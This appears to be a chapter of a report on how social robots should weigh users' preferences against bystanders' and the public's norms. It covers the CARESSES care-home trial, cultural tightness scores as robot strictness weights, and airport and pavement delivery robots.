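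The visitor needs to know where the robot is, which doesn't require a voice, and the patient needs to avoid sudden speech but may tolerate some other sounds. A soft, steady tone that starts before the robot enters the corridor might suit both. Two of Han and colleagues' participants suggested a soft beep. The robot could also alert the visitor through her phone, or come at fixed times so the patient can prepare. The hospital would have to try these options with both people, because a tone quiet enough for him may be too faint for her.

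If none of them works, the hospital has to compare the possible harm to each person. A collision could cause a lasting injury, which is a reason for the robot to make a sound, but repeated pain in a room the patient can't leave is also a serious harm. It would be better to keep the robot out of the corridor while both people are there and have a porter bring the supplies. The delivery will be more expensive, but both people will be able to keep using the ward.

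## Adapting to one user when others share the space

A robot that averages people's views or follows the majority treats everyone alike, so it will sometimes fail people such as a blind visitor or an autistic patient in a ward corridor. It can avoid this by adapting to each person when it is alone with them. But when two residents share a bedroom, both hear anything the robot says aloud to one of them.

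### From a group's norms to one person's preferences

When a robot first meets someone, it knows nothing about her preferences, so it has to start from what similar people usually want. It can then give her own answers more weight as they accumulate. A simple way to do this is

estimate = (k × group mean + n × her mean) ÷ (k + n)

Here n is the number of answers she has given, and k is the number she must give before her answers count as much as the group mean.

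Suppose residents rate a robot that chats at breakfast at +1 on average, but Mrs. Smith rates it −2 whenever it asks her. If the robot gives the group mean the weight of four answers (k = 4), its estimate of her rating falls to 0.4 after one answer, 0 after two and −0.3 after three, and it then stops chatting. The more residents disagree about breakfast chat, the less accurately the group mean predicts any one person's rating, and the smaller k should be. With a k of 0.5, the estimate would drop to −1 after her first answer.

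CARESSES, a joint project of the European Union and Japan, applied this idea to robots that care for older people. According to *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018), it started in 2017 and aimed to build a robot that takes account of a person's culture. Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021), in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents*, describe its three-layer knowledge base. The bottom layer lists topics for all cultures together, so the robot can discover that an English resident loves espresso. For each culture, the middle layer holds suitable sentences about each topic and the probability that a member of that culture likes the topic. *Sustainable Cloud Services for Verbal Interaction with Embodied Agents* (2022) calls this probability "likeliness". The top layer stores what the robot has learned about the individual.

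The robot starts from the culture a person says they identify with, which is safer than guessing from a name or a face. In an example conversation, it tells Mrs. Dorothy Smith that many English people love tea and asks whether she does. She says yes, and her personal entry for tea is higher than the entry for English people in general. If she had said no, the robot would have lowered hers. *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022) explains that the robot links what holds for the group to what may hold for the person through a Bayesian network, which maps how the probability of one claim depends on others. The robot updates the network whenever it gets new evidence.

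*Can Current Methods in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Make Robots Culturally Robust?* argues that cultural stereotypes overwhelm this field and that existing methods can't represent culture adequately. CARESSES reduces the risk of stereotyping by treating every cultural claim as only probable and letting the user correct it. But its first guesses came from nursing experts and internet searches, so they may be wrong about the group as well as the person. A wrong guess about tea leads only to an awkward question, but the robot should always ask before helping someone undress, whatever the person's culture.

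The knowledge base mostly records the user's preferences rather than norms, and its entries contain nothing about what anyone else in the room would accept. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) proposes a way for a robot to adapt when it switches from one person to another, and as one person changes over time. Neither covers two people present at once.

### The care-home trial

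In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (2021), Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues tested the robot in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Staff nominated 134 residents, and 33 completed the trial. Fifteen identified with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and three with Japanese culture. Their average age was 82.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of two versions of the robot Pepper or to their usual care. Those with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. They could talk to it, play games, listen to music or call relatives.

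The full version knew the resident's culture from the start. It might wave to an English resident and bring up football or the Second World War. In the second week, it adapted to the individual and extended what it learned to related topics. If a resident said he liked sumo wrestling, for example, it would guess that he might like other parts of Japanese culture. The limited version didn't know the resident's culture and might greet an English resident with a bow. It also adapted to individual answers, but didn't extend them to other topics.

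The clearest result was for emotional wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Group | Residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Limited version | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The difference between the full version and usual care was statistically significant (p = .019), but it was the only significant one among 12 outcomes. It also came more from the 15-point fall in the usual-care group than from the rise among residents with the robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that some residents may have felt worse because they wanted a robot and didn't get one.

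Only a comparison between the two robots can show whether knowing someone's culture helps. The comparisons the researchers discuss came close to statistical significance but did not reach it. Residents also rated their robot's cultural competence out of 28. After one week, when the head start should have mattered most, the full version scored 20.8 and the limited version 19.5. By the end, the scores were 22.4 and 21.3. With so few residents, chance could easily produce gaps of this size. The trial therefore gives some support for having a robot, but very little for starting it with knowledge of the user's culture.

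The study also didn't include roommates, because only residents with their own bedrooms could take part. In a shared room, talk of the war might please one resident but distress a roommate who hadn't asked to hear about it.

### Whose things are whose

Ownership settles some of these conflicts, because it gives one person a special say over an object. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) taught a Baxter robot to respect ownership. When the robot was about to throw away a red object, a researcher told it, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot learned that the researcher owned the object and that it must not throw that object away, and it also inferred a general rule. It then left the other red objects alone because it correctly predicted that the researcher owned them too. The software predicts ownership from an object's position,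 its colour and who last handled it.

A second researcher then asked the robot to throw away one of the first researcher's objects. The robot refused and apologised. But when he claimed that the object was his alone, the robot threw it away.

The refusal shows that a robot can protect an absent person from the user who is giving it instructions. If two people both claim an object, the software can record them as joint owners, but the user can remove the first person's protection by falsely claiming to be the only owner. Tan and colleagues leave resolving conflicts between norms to future work. A robot in a shared bedroom should at least ask the first person before it destroys anything.

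The robot also has to act when it is unsure who owns something. If it is 75% certain that a wallet belongs to somebody, it leaves the wallet alone only if its threshold for obeying the rule is below 75%. The robot should again be more cautious about acts that are hard to undo, such as throwing the wallet away.

Much of what roommates argue about belongs to neither of them, such as the quiet in the room where Mrs. Smith plays her own radio.

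### Adjustable walking styles

Robots that move among people can adapt too, which directly affects bystanders. In *SoGuDiff* (2026), Schaible, Ji and colleagues describe a navigation system with four settings, each running from −1 to +1. The settings control how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it gives way and how carefully it avoids moving through groups. An operator can change them without retraining the system.

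The settings worked in 500 simulated scenes. Raising the distance setting from its lowest to its highest value increased the average distance to the nearest pedestrian from 2.27 to 3.28 metres. The passing setting switched the robot from passing people mostly on one side to passing them mostly on the other, which would suit a move between countries with different walking conventions.

A user in a hurry might want the robot to give way as little as possible. In the simulation, changing the setting that controls this from +1 to −1 increased the share of time the robot spent cutting across in front of pedestrians from 0.58% to 3.00%. This benefits the user but makes everyone else in the corridor step back.

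Settings can also interfere with each other. With the group setting at +1 and the others neutral, the robot spent 7.5% of its time between people who were walking or standing together. When the researchers also let it pass as close to people as possible, this rose to 17.2%, nearly as high as with all four settings neutral. An operator who wanted a fast but considerate robot might therefore get one that is fast but not considerate.

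The simulated pedestrians didn't react to the robot, and the demonstrations with a real robot didn't include ratings from the people it passed. Schaible and colleagues suggest that a future version could choose its style based on the social situation. It would then need a rule for whose wishes to follow.

### A threshold for bystanders

One such rule lets the robot please its user as much as it can without doing anything a bystander finds unacceptable:

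choose the action a with the highest u(a), provided that r_b(a) ≥ t for every bystander b

Here u(a) is the user's rating of the action, r_b(a) is bystander b's rating and t is the threshold.

Suppose Mrs. Smith has hearing loss and the robot needs to tell her that lunch is ready. It can speak loudly, speak softly or show captions on a tablet. Her roommate, Mrs. Jones, is resting. The ratings are invented:

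| Option | Mrs. Smith (user) | Mrs. Jones (bystander) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud speech | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Soft speech | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Captions | +2 | 0 | +1 |

A threshold of 0 rules out loud speech, so the robot uses captions, which Mrs. Smith prefers to soft speech. Without Mrs. Jones, it would speak loudly.

The threshold determines how the two women share the burden. At −3, the robot speaks loudly, as if Mrs. Jones were not there. Above −3 and up to 0, it uses captions. Between 0 and +1, only soft speech passes, and Mrs. Smith misses the announcement.

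Averaging also favours captions here, but the two rules choose differently if Mrs. Smith has poor eyesight and rates captions −1. Loud speech then has the best average, so an averaging robot would use it even though it bothers Mrs. Jones. The threshold rule would still choose captions, which Mrs. Smith can barely read, because it protects only bystanders. For someone with hearing loss, a message she can understand may be an access need, and a roommate's mild irritation shouldn't be enough to block it.

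Like the worst-off rule, this one favours people who mark harshly. Staff could avoid the scale by asking Mrs. Jones directly which options she would accept. If she has dementia, a relative or carer may have to answer for her, and may misjudge what she would accept.

Mrs. Smith's own ratings may change when somebody else is present. She might like the robot to announce lunch loudly, but not a reminder about incontinence pads. In *For You, Not for Everyone*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026) tested a similar situation with a robot that taught Japanese words to 40 people. A stranger or acquaintance sat two metres away while the robot mocked each participant's pronunciation and handwriting. For half the participants, it spoke the criticism aloud. For the others, it looked round for the bystander, turned its screen away and silently showed the criticism there.

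Participants rated the second robot higher than the first for privacy awareness (5.84 against 3.36 out of 7) and social competence (4.85 against 3.53). They reported less embarrassment on average with the second robot, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some were embarrassed by the remarks themselves, which were rude in either form. The bystander was a member of the research team whose opinion nobody measured, so the experiment shows only what users want from a robot when others are present.

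### When no option passes

Suppose the tablet's battery is flat and Mrs. Jones has a migraine, so she now rates soft speech −1. Then neither kind of speech passes a threshold of 0, so the rule gives no answer.

Lowering the threshold until something passes would be a mistake here. At −1 the robot would speak softly, which would disturb Mrs. Jones without Mrs. Smith hearing a word. Silence would almost always satisfy the bystander, so if it is an option, the rule will make the robot stay silent whenever every other option fails. That is fine for a message about lunch if a care worker will come round anyway, but dangerous for a message about a heart tablet.

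The robot should therefore look for more options before it accepts a bad one. It could send the message to Mrs. Smith's hearing aids, ask her to come into the corridor, or wait until Mrs. Jones leaves. If the message can't wait, it could fetch a nurse. In a fire, it should speak as loudly as it can. That exception belongs among the fixed limits because Mrs. Jones's rating of loud speech did not cover fires.

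The rule gives every bystander a veto, so it works worse as the room fills up. If each person has a 90% chance of accepting an option, independently of the others, the option will pass 90% of the time with one bystander, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. A robot in a busy lobby could hardly do anything for its users. It would make more sense there to require acceptance from most people and keep the veto for serious harm. A veto over noise is much more reasonable in a bedroom, where Mrs. Jones can't easily leave.

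### Guests, children and domestic workers

Smart speakers and cameras have already created this problem in many homes. Nilgar and colleagues cite research in which people who shared a smart speaker worried about housemates overhearing their calls. They also cite interviews in which people wanted control over what their devices said or displayed when visitors came.

People tend to accept devices more readily when they use them themselves. Most participants in *Is it always watching?* (2025) had little or no concern about privacy or security when they imagined buying a social robot for themselves. When they imagined a child as its main user, most raised a concern, such as the child's data or social development. When they imagined sharing the robot with their household, their main privacy concern was confidentiality. Participants were reacting to imagined robots, and living with one could make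 people more relaxed or more worried.

Bystanders' views depend on their relationship to the owner. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) reviews research on visitors, residents, neighbours and passers-by. Family and close friends tend to worry less about how a device uses their data, while people who don't know the owner or have no control over the space often feel uneasy. A threshold that the household finds comfortable may therefore be too low for its guests.

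Domestic workers are the least able to object. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) reviews research that found they often work under surveillance technology that they have no authority over, although most of these studies come from Western countries. If an employer asks a cleaner whether she minds the robot's camera, she may say no to keep her job. The robot would then record a 0 and keep filming. An employment agency or union could collect workers' views anonymously, and a robot could turn its camera off by default in rooms where someone is working.

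*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) analyzed major brands' English-language privacy policies and found that those that mention bystanders usually do so in obscure disclaimers that pass responsibility to the device's owner. The policies give owners almost no practical way to meet that responsibility. A robot with a bystander threshold would give them at least one way to do so.

### Where only the user is affected

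A robot might be able to adapt without consulting bystanders when an action affects only its user, but someone has to decide which actions qualify. If Mrs. Smith wants her captions in large yellow letters, for example, nobody else needs a say. Adapting freely in such cases would spare bystanders many pointless questions.

Mrs. Smith is a poor judge of whether her radio bothers anyone, because she gains by deciding that it doesn't. Mrs. Jones knows best what reaches her bed, but she could claim that anything affects her. For example, if she disapproves of gambling, she may object when the robot uses the tablet to place a silent bet for Mrs. Smith. She may even be stating a norm and not just a preference. If disapproval alone counted as an effect, the user would have almost nothing left to decide.

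A better test is whether the action changes what another person hears, sees or smells, where she can go, what happens to her belongings, or what the robot records or reveals about her. The silent bet changes none of these, but loud speech, a bright screen at night and a camera pointed across the room each change at least one. The care home could draw up the list with residents and let any of them propose additions, so that neither roommate decides alone.

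Adapting to one user can also affect people outside the room. Before the CARESSES trial, researchers gave the robots contact details for residents' close relatives so that residents could call their families. If a resident tells the robot about her son's divorce, the conversation affects him even though he is in another town. The robot can listen to her, but it shouldn't repeat the story to the next visitor.

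All of this assumes the robot can detect who is there. Nilgar and colleagues' robot swept its head about 45° to each side and had to detect another person in three consecutive camera frames. The researchers had checked beforehand that it could detect someone in the bystander's fixed seat, which would be much easier than finding a roommate behind a curtain, but they did not record how often it succeeded during the experiment.

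Even a good detector can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose Mrs. Jones is in the room 80% of the time, and the robot fails to notice her in one scan out of ten but never sees someone who isn't there. When a scan finds nobody, the chance that she is present is

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 29%

Loud speech scores one point higher than captions for Mrs. Smith but three points lower for Mrs. Jones if she is present. A robot that maximised the average would therefore speak loudly whenever the chance of her being present was below a third, as it is here. A robot that treated the threshold as binding would keep using captions. A second scan would cut the chance to about 4% if its errors were independent of the first scan's, but a curtain would hide her from both.

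A robot that can't reliably detect bystanders should assume they are present wherever they usually are. In a double room, that means using captions by default, even though Mrs. Smith prefers speech and will sometimes be alone. Better sensors would let the robot use speech more often, but they would also monitor Mrs. Jones more closely, which she may mind more than the noise. Staff could instead tell the robot when Mrs. Jones goes out, or she could have a switch by her bed that turns off loud speech, though she would have to be awake to use it.

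## Tight and loose cultures, and how strictly a robot follows norms

A delivery robot in a hospital reaches the lift just as the doors open. According to *Equanimity in HRI* (2026), it should let the people inside get out before it enters. But the delivery may be urgent, so the robot needs a way to weigh the delay against the rudeness of pushing in. Designers might want it to accept longer delays in societies that tolerate rudeness much less than others do.

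### A weight for breaking norms

The planning software that Malle and colleagues describe gives each norm its own strength. A designer could add one setting for how much norms in general count against getting the job done:

total cost = task cost + strictness weight × severity of the violation

The robot picks the action with the lowest total penalty. Suppose that waiting for the passengers has a penalty of 8 for lost time and breaks no norm, while pushing in loses no time but is a violation with a severity of 5. With a strictness weight of 1, pushing in has a total penalty of 5, so the robot breaks the norm. With a weight of 2, pushing in has a penalty of 10, so the robot waits. Its choice changes at a weight of 1.6, where both options have a penalty of 8.

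Li and colleagues found that their Chinese participants favored knocking at the bathroom door and keeping right in the hallway more strongly than their American participants did. They therefore concluded that "in these cases" a household robot for Chinese users should have stronger norms, and stronger sanctions for breaking them, than one for Americans.

The phrase "in these cases" limits the proposal to the bathroom and the hallway. A manufacturer selling robots in thirty countries would probably prefer one strictness weight per country, and psychologists have already published national scores that look suitable. These scores measure tightness-looseness, which is how strong a society's norms are and how little deviation it tolerates.

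### Thirty-three nations

The best-known scores come from Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*. Between 2000 and 2003 they surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, about 200 in each. Roughly half were students, and the rest had a wide range of jobs.

Respondents rated six statements about their country from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Five counted towards tightness, namely that the country has many social norms, that expectations are clear in most situations, that people agree about what is appropriate, that others strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour, and that people almost always comply with the norms. The other, that people are free to behave as they like, counted towards looseness.

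Ukraine had the lowest score, 1.6, and Pakistan the highest, 12.3. The United States scored 5.1, China 7.9 and Japan 8.6. Eastern countries tended to be tighter than Western ones, but Norway (9.5) scored higher than China or Japan, and Hong Kong (6.3) scored lower than the United Kingdom (6.9).

The scores make the differences look larger than they were. The researchers subtracted each person's average answer across the whole survey to remove any general habit of agreeing, and later multiplied the results by ten. The gap of 2.8 between the United States and China is therefore about 0.28 of a point on the six-point scale. Even Ukraine and Pakistan were only about one point apart.

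The same people also rated 12 behaviours in each of 15 situations, using a version of Price and Bouffard's grid. Situational constraint was higher in tight nations, with a correlation of 0.55. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it contradicts the sentence before it and is evidently a slip.) Tightness scores thus account for about 30% of the variation in constraint between nations, so people's ratings of how strict their country is are only a rough guide to how they judge particular acts.

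People may judge their own country by local standards, so evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions is especially useful. Public clocks were more accurate in tighter nations, and fewer people there reported writing with their left hand. Both correlations were about 0.6, so the six statements seem to measure real differences between nations.

Gelfand and colleagues explain tightness by the threats a society has faced. People facing floods, invasions, food shortages or epidemics need to coordinate, and strong norms backed by punishment help them do it. After adjusting for national wealth, the researchers found that tighter nations had suffered more natural disasters (a correlation of 0.47), more territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (0.41) and more food deprivation (0.52). Tightness correlated most strongly with population density in the year 1500 (0.77), but the p-value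 of .01 implies that only about a dozen nations had data.

Tight nations were also more likely to keep the death penalty (0.60) and had less open media (−0.53) and fewer burglaries (−0.47). The researchers warn that cause and effect probably run in both directions. Even if threats explain why a nation is strict overall, they don't predict which of its norms are strict, so a history of flooding can't be used to work out how strict a nation's norms for lifts are.

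### What nationality predicts about one person

A robot has to deal with individuals, so it matters how much people within a nation differ. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It would be 1 if everyone in a nation gave the same answer and only nations differed, and close to 0 if knowing a person's nationality were no help in guessing their answer. It can be calculated from two numbers:

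intraclass correlation = (F − 1) ÷ (F + k − 1)

F compares the variation between nations with the variation within them, and k is the average number of people per nation. For the tightness scale, F was 31.23 and k was about 206. This gives (31.23 − 1) ÷ (31.23 + 206 − 1) = 0.13, which matches the paper's figure. Nationality therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in individual answers.

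The national averages are very reliable, because each combines the answers of about 200 people. But knowing someone's nationality would reduce the typical error in guessing their answer by only about 7%. If answers follow a bell curve in each country, there is about a 61% chance that a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would describe China as tighter than a randomly chosen American would describe the United States.

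The 13% also concerns how people describe their country, not how strict they are themselves. An easygoing man in Singapore can truthfully report that Singapore is strict. He might not mind a robot pushing past him, but his answers to the six statements would not show that.

Nationality mattered more when people rated specific behaviours. The intraclass correlation for situational constraint was 0.31 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.36 for individual situations. A designer who wants to know how a robot should act in a given country would therefore learn more from these ratings than from the tightness scores.

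### Regions and social classes

The American score comes from 199 people in Washington, DC, Maryland and Virginia, and the Chinese score from 235 people in Beijing. Other parts of both countries may be quite different.

Harrington and Gelfand (2014), in *Tightness–looseness across the 50 united states*, scored each American state by how strongly it punishes and how much latitude it allows. Crosscut's *Washington vs. Oregon* (2014) reports that Mississippi was the tightest state, at 78.86, and California the loosest, at 27.37. Oregon and Washington were close to California, at 30.07 and 31.06. These scores are on a different scale from the national ones, so they can't be used to tell whether Mississippi is tighter than a country such as Norway. A measure based partly on punishment may also reflect a state's courts more than its people's manners.

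Tightness also varies across China's 31 provinces, according to research by Chua and others cited in Wilson and Calanchini (2026). It may vary even within a town. Harrington (2017) argues in a doctoral dissertation that working-class people have stronger norms and tolerate less deviation than middle-class people in the same country. If that is right, porters and consultants who share a hospital lift may disagree about how strictly the robot should follow norms, and a national weight would treat them alike.

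### Estonia and Greece

Even a correct national score would leave out differences between settings. Realo, Linnamägi and Gelfand (2015), in *The cultural dimension of tightness–looseness*, analysed the Estonian and Greek answers to the grid in more detail, with three behaviours added. The 200 Estonians and 276 Greeks had rated each behaviour from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). These are the averages for some of the settings, where a low number means high constraint:

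| Setting | Estonia | Greece | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 2.30 | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Doctor's office | 2.86 | 2.75 | 0.11 |
| Library | 3.42 | 2.43 | 0.99 |
| Workplace | 3.75 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| Pavement | 4.12 | 4.07 | 0.05 |
| Bedroom | 5.54 | 5.23 | 0.31 |
| All 15 settings | 3.66 | 3.22 | 0.44 |

Greece was stricter than Estonia overall, but the gap between a job interview and a bedroom within Estonia was more than seven times the gap between the two countries. Both countries ranked the settings in nearly the same order. Gelfand and Lun (2013) report a similar pattern across more nations in *The culture of the situation*, with an average correlation of 0.95 between nations in how they ranked the 15 situations.

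The difference between Estonia and Greece was also concentrated in a few settings. If a company moved the waiting-room robot from Tallinn to Athens and made it stricter by the average difference between the two countries, the change would be too large in a doctor's office, where the countries hardly differed, and too small in a library.

Estonians and Greeks rated some behaviours very differently. Nationality accounted for about half of the variation in ratings of arguing in a classroom or at work, which Estonians found much more acceptable. Realo and colleagues suggest that Greeks expect more deference to teachers and bosses, so a robot that questions a supervisor's instructions might seem helpful in Estonia but insolent in Greece. The two translations of "argue" may also have differed in tone, with one closer to "debate" and the other to "quarrel". Singing at a funeral was rated highly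 appropriate in Estonia but among the least appropriate behaviours in Greece, where the custom of singing laments has faded.

The samples were not well matched, because 87% of the Estonians were women, compared with 57% of the Greeks.

To test whether people behave as these ratings suggest, the researchers sent observers to eight kinds of public place in Tallinn and Athens. In each 20-minute session, two observers independently counted what people did. Six of the places and 14 of the behaviours had also appeared in the survey. People generally did more of what respondents considered appropriate. The correlations ranged from 0.38 in Estonian parks to 0.86 at a Greek funeral, and seven of the 12 were statistically significant.

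This supports using ratings to learn what is normal within a country. It is much weaker evidence that the countries differ, because people in both talk more often than they belch, and that alone would produce a good correlation. When Realo and colleagues compared how Estonians and Greeks behaved, they found significant differences in only two of the eight places, funerals and pavements, and the ratings for pavements had barely differed. But the observers held only one or two sessions in each place, and they didn't visit libraries, classrooms or workplaces, where the two countries' ratings differed most.

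### One weight for a whole country

Tightness scores don't convert into strictness weights, because the scores have no true zero and their ratios are therefore meaningless. If the American robot has a weight of 1 and the weights are proportional to the scores, the Chinese robot's weight is 7.9 ÷ 5.1 = 1.55. Its penalty for pushing into the lift would then be 7.7, and it would still push in. A Norwegian robot would have a weight of 1.86 and would wait. But a designer could just as well have started the scale from another number and made the Chinese robot wait too.

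Multiplying by a national weight may also count the same strictness twice. If the severity of 5 came from American ratings, it needs some correction for a robot in China. But if the designer asked Chinese people how bad it is for a robot to push into a lift, their answers already reflect how strict they are, and the weight would exaggerate the severity.

A more serious problem is that a single weight makes a robot stricter or more relaxed about everything. The survey of 90 societies found that permissive societies are stricter than others about some acts, so a low weight could make a robot too casual about the things their people mind, such as talking during a film. Gelfand (2012) notes that every culture has tight and loose areas, and suggests that the areas a country cares about most may become tight, such as individual rights in the United States.

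The weight doesn't change the robot's choice when each option breaks a norm and the task costs are equal. In Li and colleagues' bathroom emergency, bursting in invades the owner's privacy, while knocking delays the rescue and so breaks a norm of safety. If these violations have severities of 4 and 5, a weight of 1 gives costs of 4 and 5, and a weight of 2 gives 8 and 10, so the robot bursts in either way. To make it knock, as the Chinese participants preferred, a designer would have to raise the severity of invading privacy relative to that of delaying help. Li and colleagues' proposal makes sense as advice to adjust particular norms, but a national weight can't make the robot knock in their own example.

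### Strictness towards robots

People who are strict with each other may not be equally strict with robots. In Li and colleagues' survey, it was the Americans, from the looser country, who tended to treat the robot as a machine that should obey fixed rules and its owner's commands.

Breaking a minor norm can make a good impression. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes a card-game experiment in which cheating and insults left people with lasting negative feelings, while cursing amused them. The paper also cites research on people in which breaking a norm nobody considers critical strengthened the sense of belonging to a group. A high strictness weight would suppress harmless swearing along with cheating, though a care home might well want both suppressed.

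There is little direct evidence on tightness and robots. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) point out that research on the psychology of technology has largely ignored culture. No experiment seems to have compared how people in tight and loose societies react when a robot breaks a norm in front of them.

The closest evidence is about AI that resembles a person. *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services* draws on more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, and finds that tightness makes people less keen on AI services with human-like features. Its proposed explanation is that strict norms make people more anxious about social interaction, and human-like services trigger that anxiety. If this extends to robots, a company entering a tight country might do better to make its robot look and sound less human than to make it follow etiquette more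 strictly. But these studies tested what people think of human-like features, not how much they mind a robot's bad manners.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining disparities in robot applications among nations and regions*, predict that people in tight cultures such as Singapore, Japan and China will innovate more in industrial robotics, because the industry is young and has few rules. Even if they are right, people in a country with many factory robots can still be strict about how to behave in places such as lifts.

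### Asking how long the robot should wait

Instead of using national scores, a hospital can ask its own patients, visitors and staff how long a robot should wait before it may push into a lift. If they answer 15 seconds, and the robot's penalty for each second of delay is 1, then the penalty for pushing in should be 15. The designer doesn't need to know how much of that penalty reflects strictness and how much reflects severity. Because a second is the same length everywhere, the question also avoids most of the problems with rating scales.

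People will still disagree. Suppose one group's answers imply a strictness weight of 1 and another's imply a weight of 2. If the groups are the same size, averaging gives 1.5, which is below the switching point of 1.6, so the robot pushes in and the stricter group's preference has no effect on what it does. Following the majority has the same result if most people belong to the more relaxed group. Yet waiting would delay the relaxed group by only a few seconds, and they might not object if the designer asked them.

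Adapting to the user is riskier here. A doctor waiting upstairs for a delivery would benefit if the robot gave little weight to the norm against pushing in, but the robot would then push past people trying to leave the lift. The weight should therefore come mainly from bystanders' answers.

Whatever the weight, the robot will also break a norm when the penalty for following it is high enough. With a weight of 2, it will push into the lift whenever the penalty for waiting is more than 10. That is sensible if it is carrying blood for an operation. But the same calculation would let a robot block a kerb ramp whenever its delivery was late enough, so a fixed limit such as keeping ramps clear has to be a separate rule that the calculation can't override.

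## Operators' house rules and the norms of the public

The operator usually sets a robot's penalty for delay, and in doing so decides how often it pushes past people. A hospital can ask visitors how long its robot should wait at the lift, but it doesn't have to use their answers.

### How an instruction reaches the robot

The manufacturer normally supplies software with default settings, such as how close the robot may come to a person. The operator adds a map, marks areas to visit or avoid, and chooses a timetable, a top speed and perhaps a script. Staff then send the robot on jobs and can often take control if it gets stuck. A house rule may be explicit, such as "greet every visitor", or it may be a setting nobody thinks of as a rule, such as a cleaning area that includes the entrance to the toilets.

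In planning software like the kind Malle and colleagues describe, an operator could enter a house rule as one more norm with its own force. If the operator made up a force of 0.9 for "greet every visitor" and the visitors' own norm against disturbing someone who is reading had a force of 0.6, the software would settle the conflict by comparing the two numbers, and the robot would interrupt the reader.

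### A lobby, a corridor and a pavement

Suppose a hotel tells its lobby robot to approach every visitor and offer help. Some guests like this, but a man who has just had bad news expects strangers to leave him alone. A robot that averaged the guests' ratings would treat them all alike. Adapting to individuals works much better here, because greeting one guest hardly affects the next. For example, the robot could approach only people who look up at it.

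A hospital might tell its robot never to give way, so that blood and medicines arrive on time. Most visitors can easily step aside. But people in a hospital expect everyone to make way for a patient on a trolley, and a robot that followed its instruction without exception would block the patient.

A delivery company wants its robot to arrive while the food is hot, but pedestrians expect vehicles on a public pavement to keep out of their way. A Chicago resident told CBS News (*Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*) that when a robot came towards his group, "we instinctively got out of its way". He objected that the space was meant for pedestrians.

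### Why an operator should have a say, and where that stops

The hotel's best argument is that it owns the lobby. It already chooses the music and sets the dress code, and guests who dislike the robot can stay elsewhere. The hospital has a duty to get blood to patients, and its staff know which deliveries are urgent. Operators also know things about their robots that the public doesn't, such as how quickly the robots can stop.

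Liability is another reason, since whoever has to answer for an accident should have some control over what causes it. The Iowa Legislature's *Chapter 321O Personal Delivery Devices* normally treats the business running a delivery robot as its operator and requires it to carry at least $500,000 of liability insurance. A customer doesn't become the operator just by ordering a delivery. But insurance covers injuries and damage, so it gives a company little reason to care about people who only have to keep stepping aside.

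None of these arguments gives a delivery company much authority over a pavement. It doesn't own the pavement, and the people walking there haven't agreed to its rules. Futurism quotes Serve Robotics' director of government affairs defending the robots as an option for the consumer and "not a mandate". That is true for customers, who can choose another kind of delivery, but pedestrians on the robot's route have no such choice.

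The company also gains from speed while other people pay for it. Suppose that waiting for pedestrians would add a minute to a trip, and that not waiting makes 40 people lose three seconds each. The robot saves 60 seconds and costs the public 120, but only the saving appears in the company's records. (The figures are invented, and for a trip that inconvenienced only ten people the company would be right to call the robot efficient.)

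### How airport passengers made room for cleaning robots

For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed this kind of inconvenience at a large European airport. They recorded six hours of video of two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, during ordinary working hours. They picked out 40 noteworthy encounters and transcribed 22 shorter clips for close analysis.

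In one clip, a robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. They stopped too, unsure whether it was letting them pass. After a few seconds they walked round it, but it set off again into the mother's path, and she had to pull her child along to get past in time. In another, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue. The people waiting moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled from side to side and eventually went round them. Outside the toilets, a robot drove between a couple and their bags, which they had to snatch out of its way.

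The robots mostly avoided collisions, and the delays were short. Cleaning staff said the robots saved time, and the robots also helped the airport look modern. But staff had to take over when a robot got into trouble, such as when one got stuck among passengers leaving a plane, and they preferred to run the robots at night. Brown and colleagues therefore ask how well robots need to perform to be acceptable. They argue that the robots seemed adequate partly because passengers and cleaners repeatedly compensated for their mistakes, and that small frustrations would add up if robots became common.

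The study can't show how often any of this happens, because the researchers chose interesting clips of two robots in one airport. Following the robots with cameras may also have drawn extra attention to them. But other fieldwork has found similar behavior. Brown and colleagues cite studies in Europe, the United States and South Korea in which people cleared a path for delivery robots, and one in Tallinn in which passers-by freed robots from the snow.

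People who step aside for a robot may be happy to help or may just want to avoid being hit. A robot that learned norms by watching the airport passengers could easily infer that people are supposed to give way to robots, and an operator who counted only collisions and complaints could make the same mistake.

### What state law leaves to cities

In the United States, state legislatures have settled much of the conflict over pavements. Virginia passed the first law on delivery robots in 2017, and Idaho passed the second. Lawmakers in both states drafted the laws with Starship Technologies, according to Route Fifty's *Food Delivery Robots Gaining Popularity* (2021). In 2020 Virginia raised its weight limit for the robots from 50 pounds to 500.

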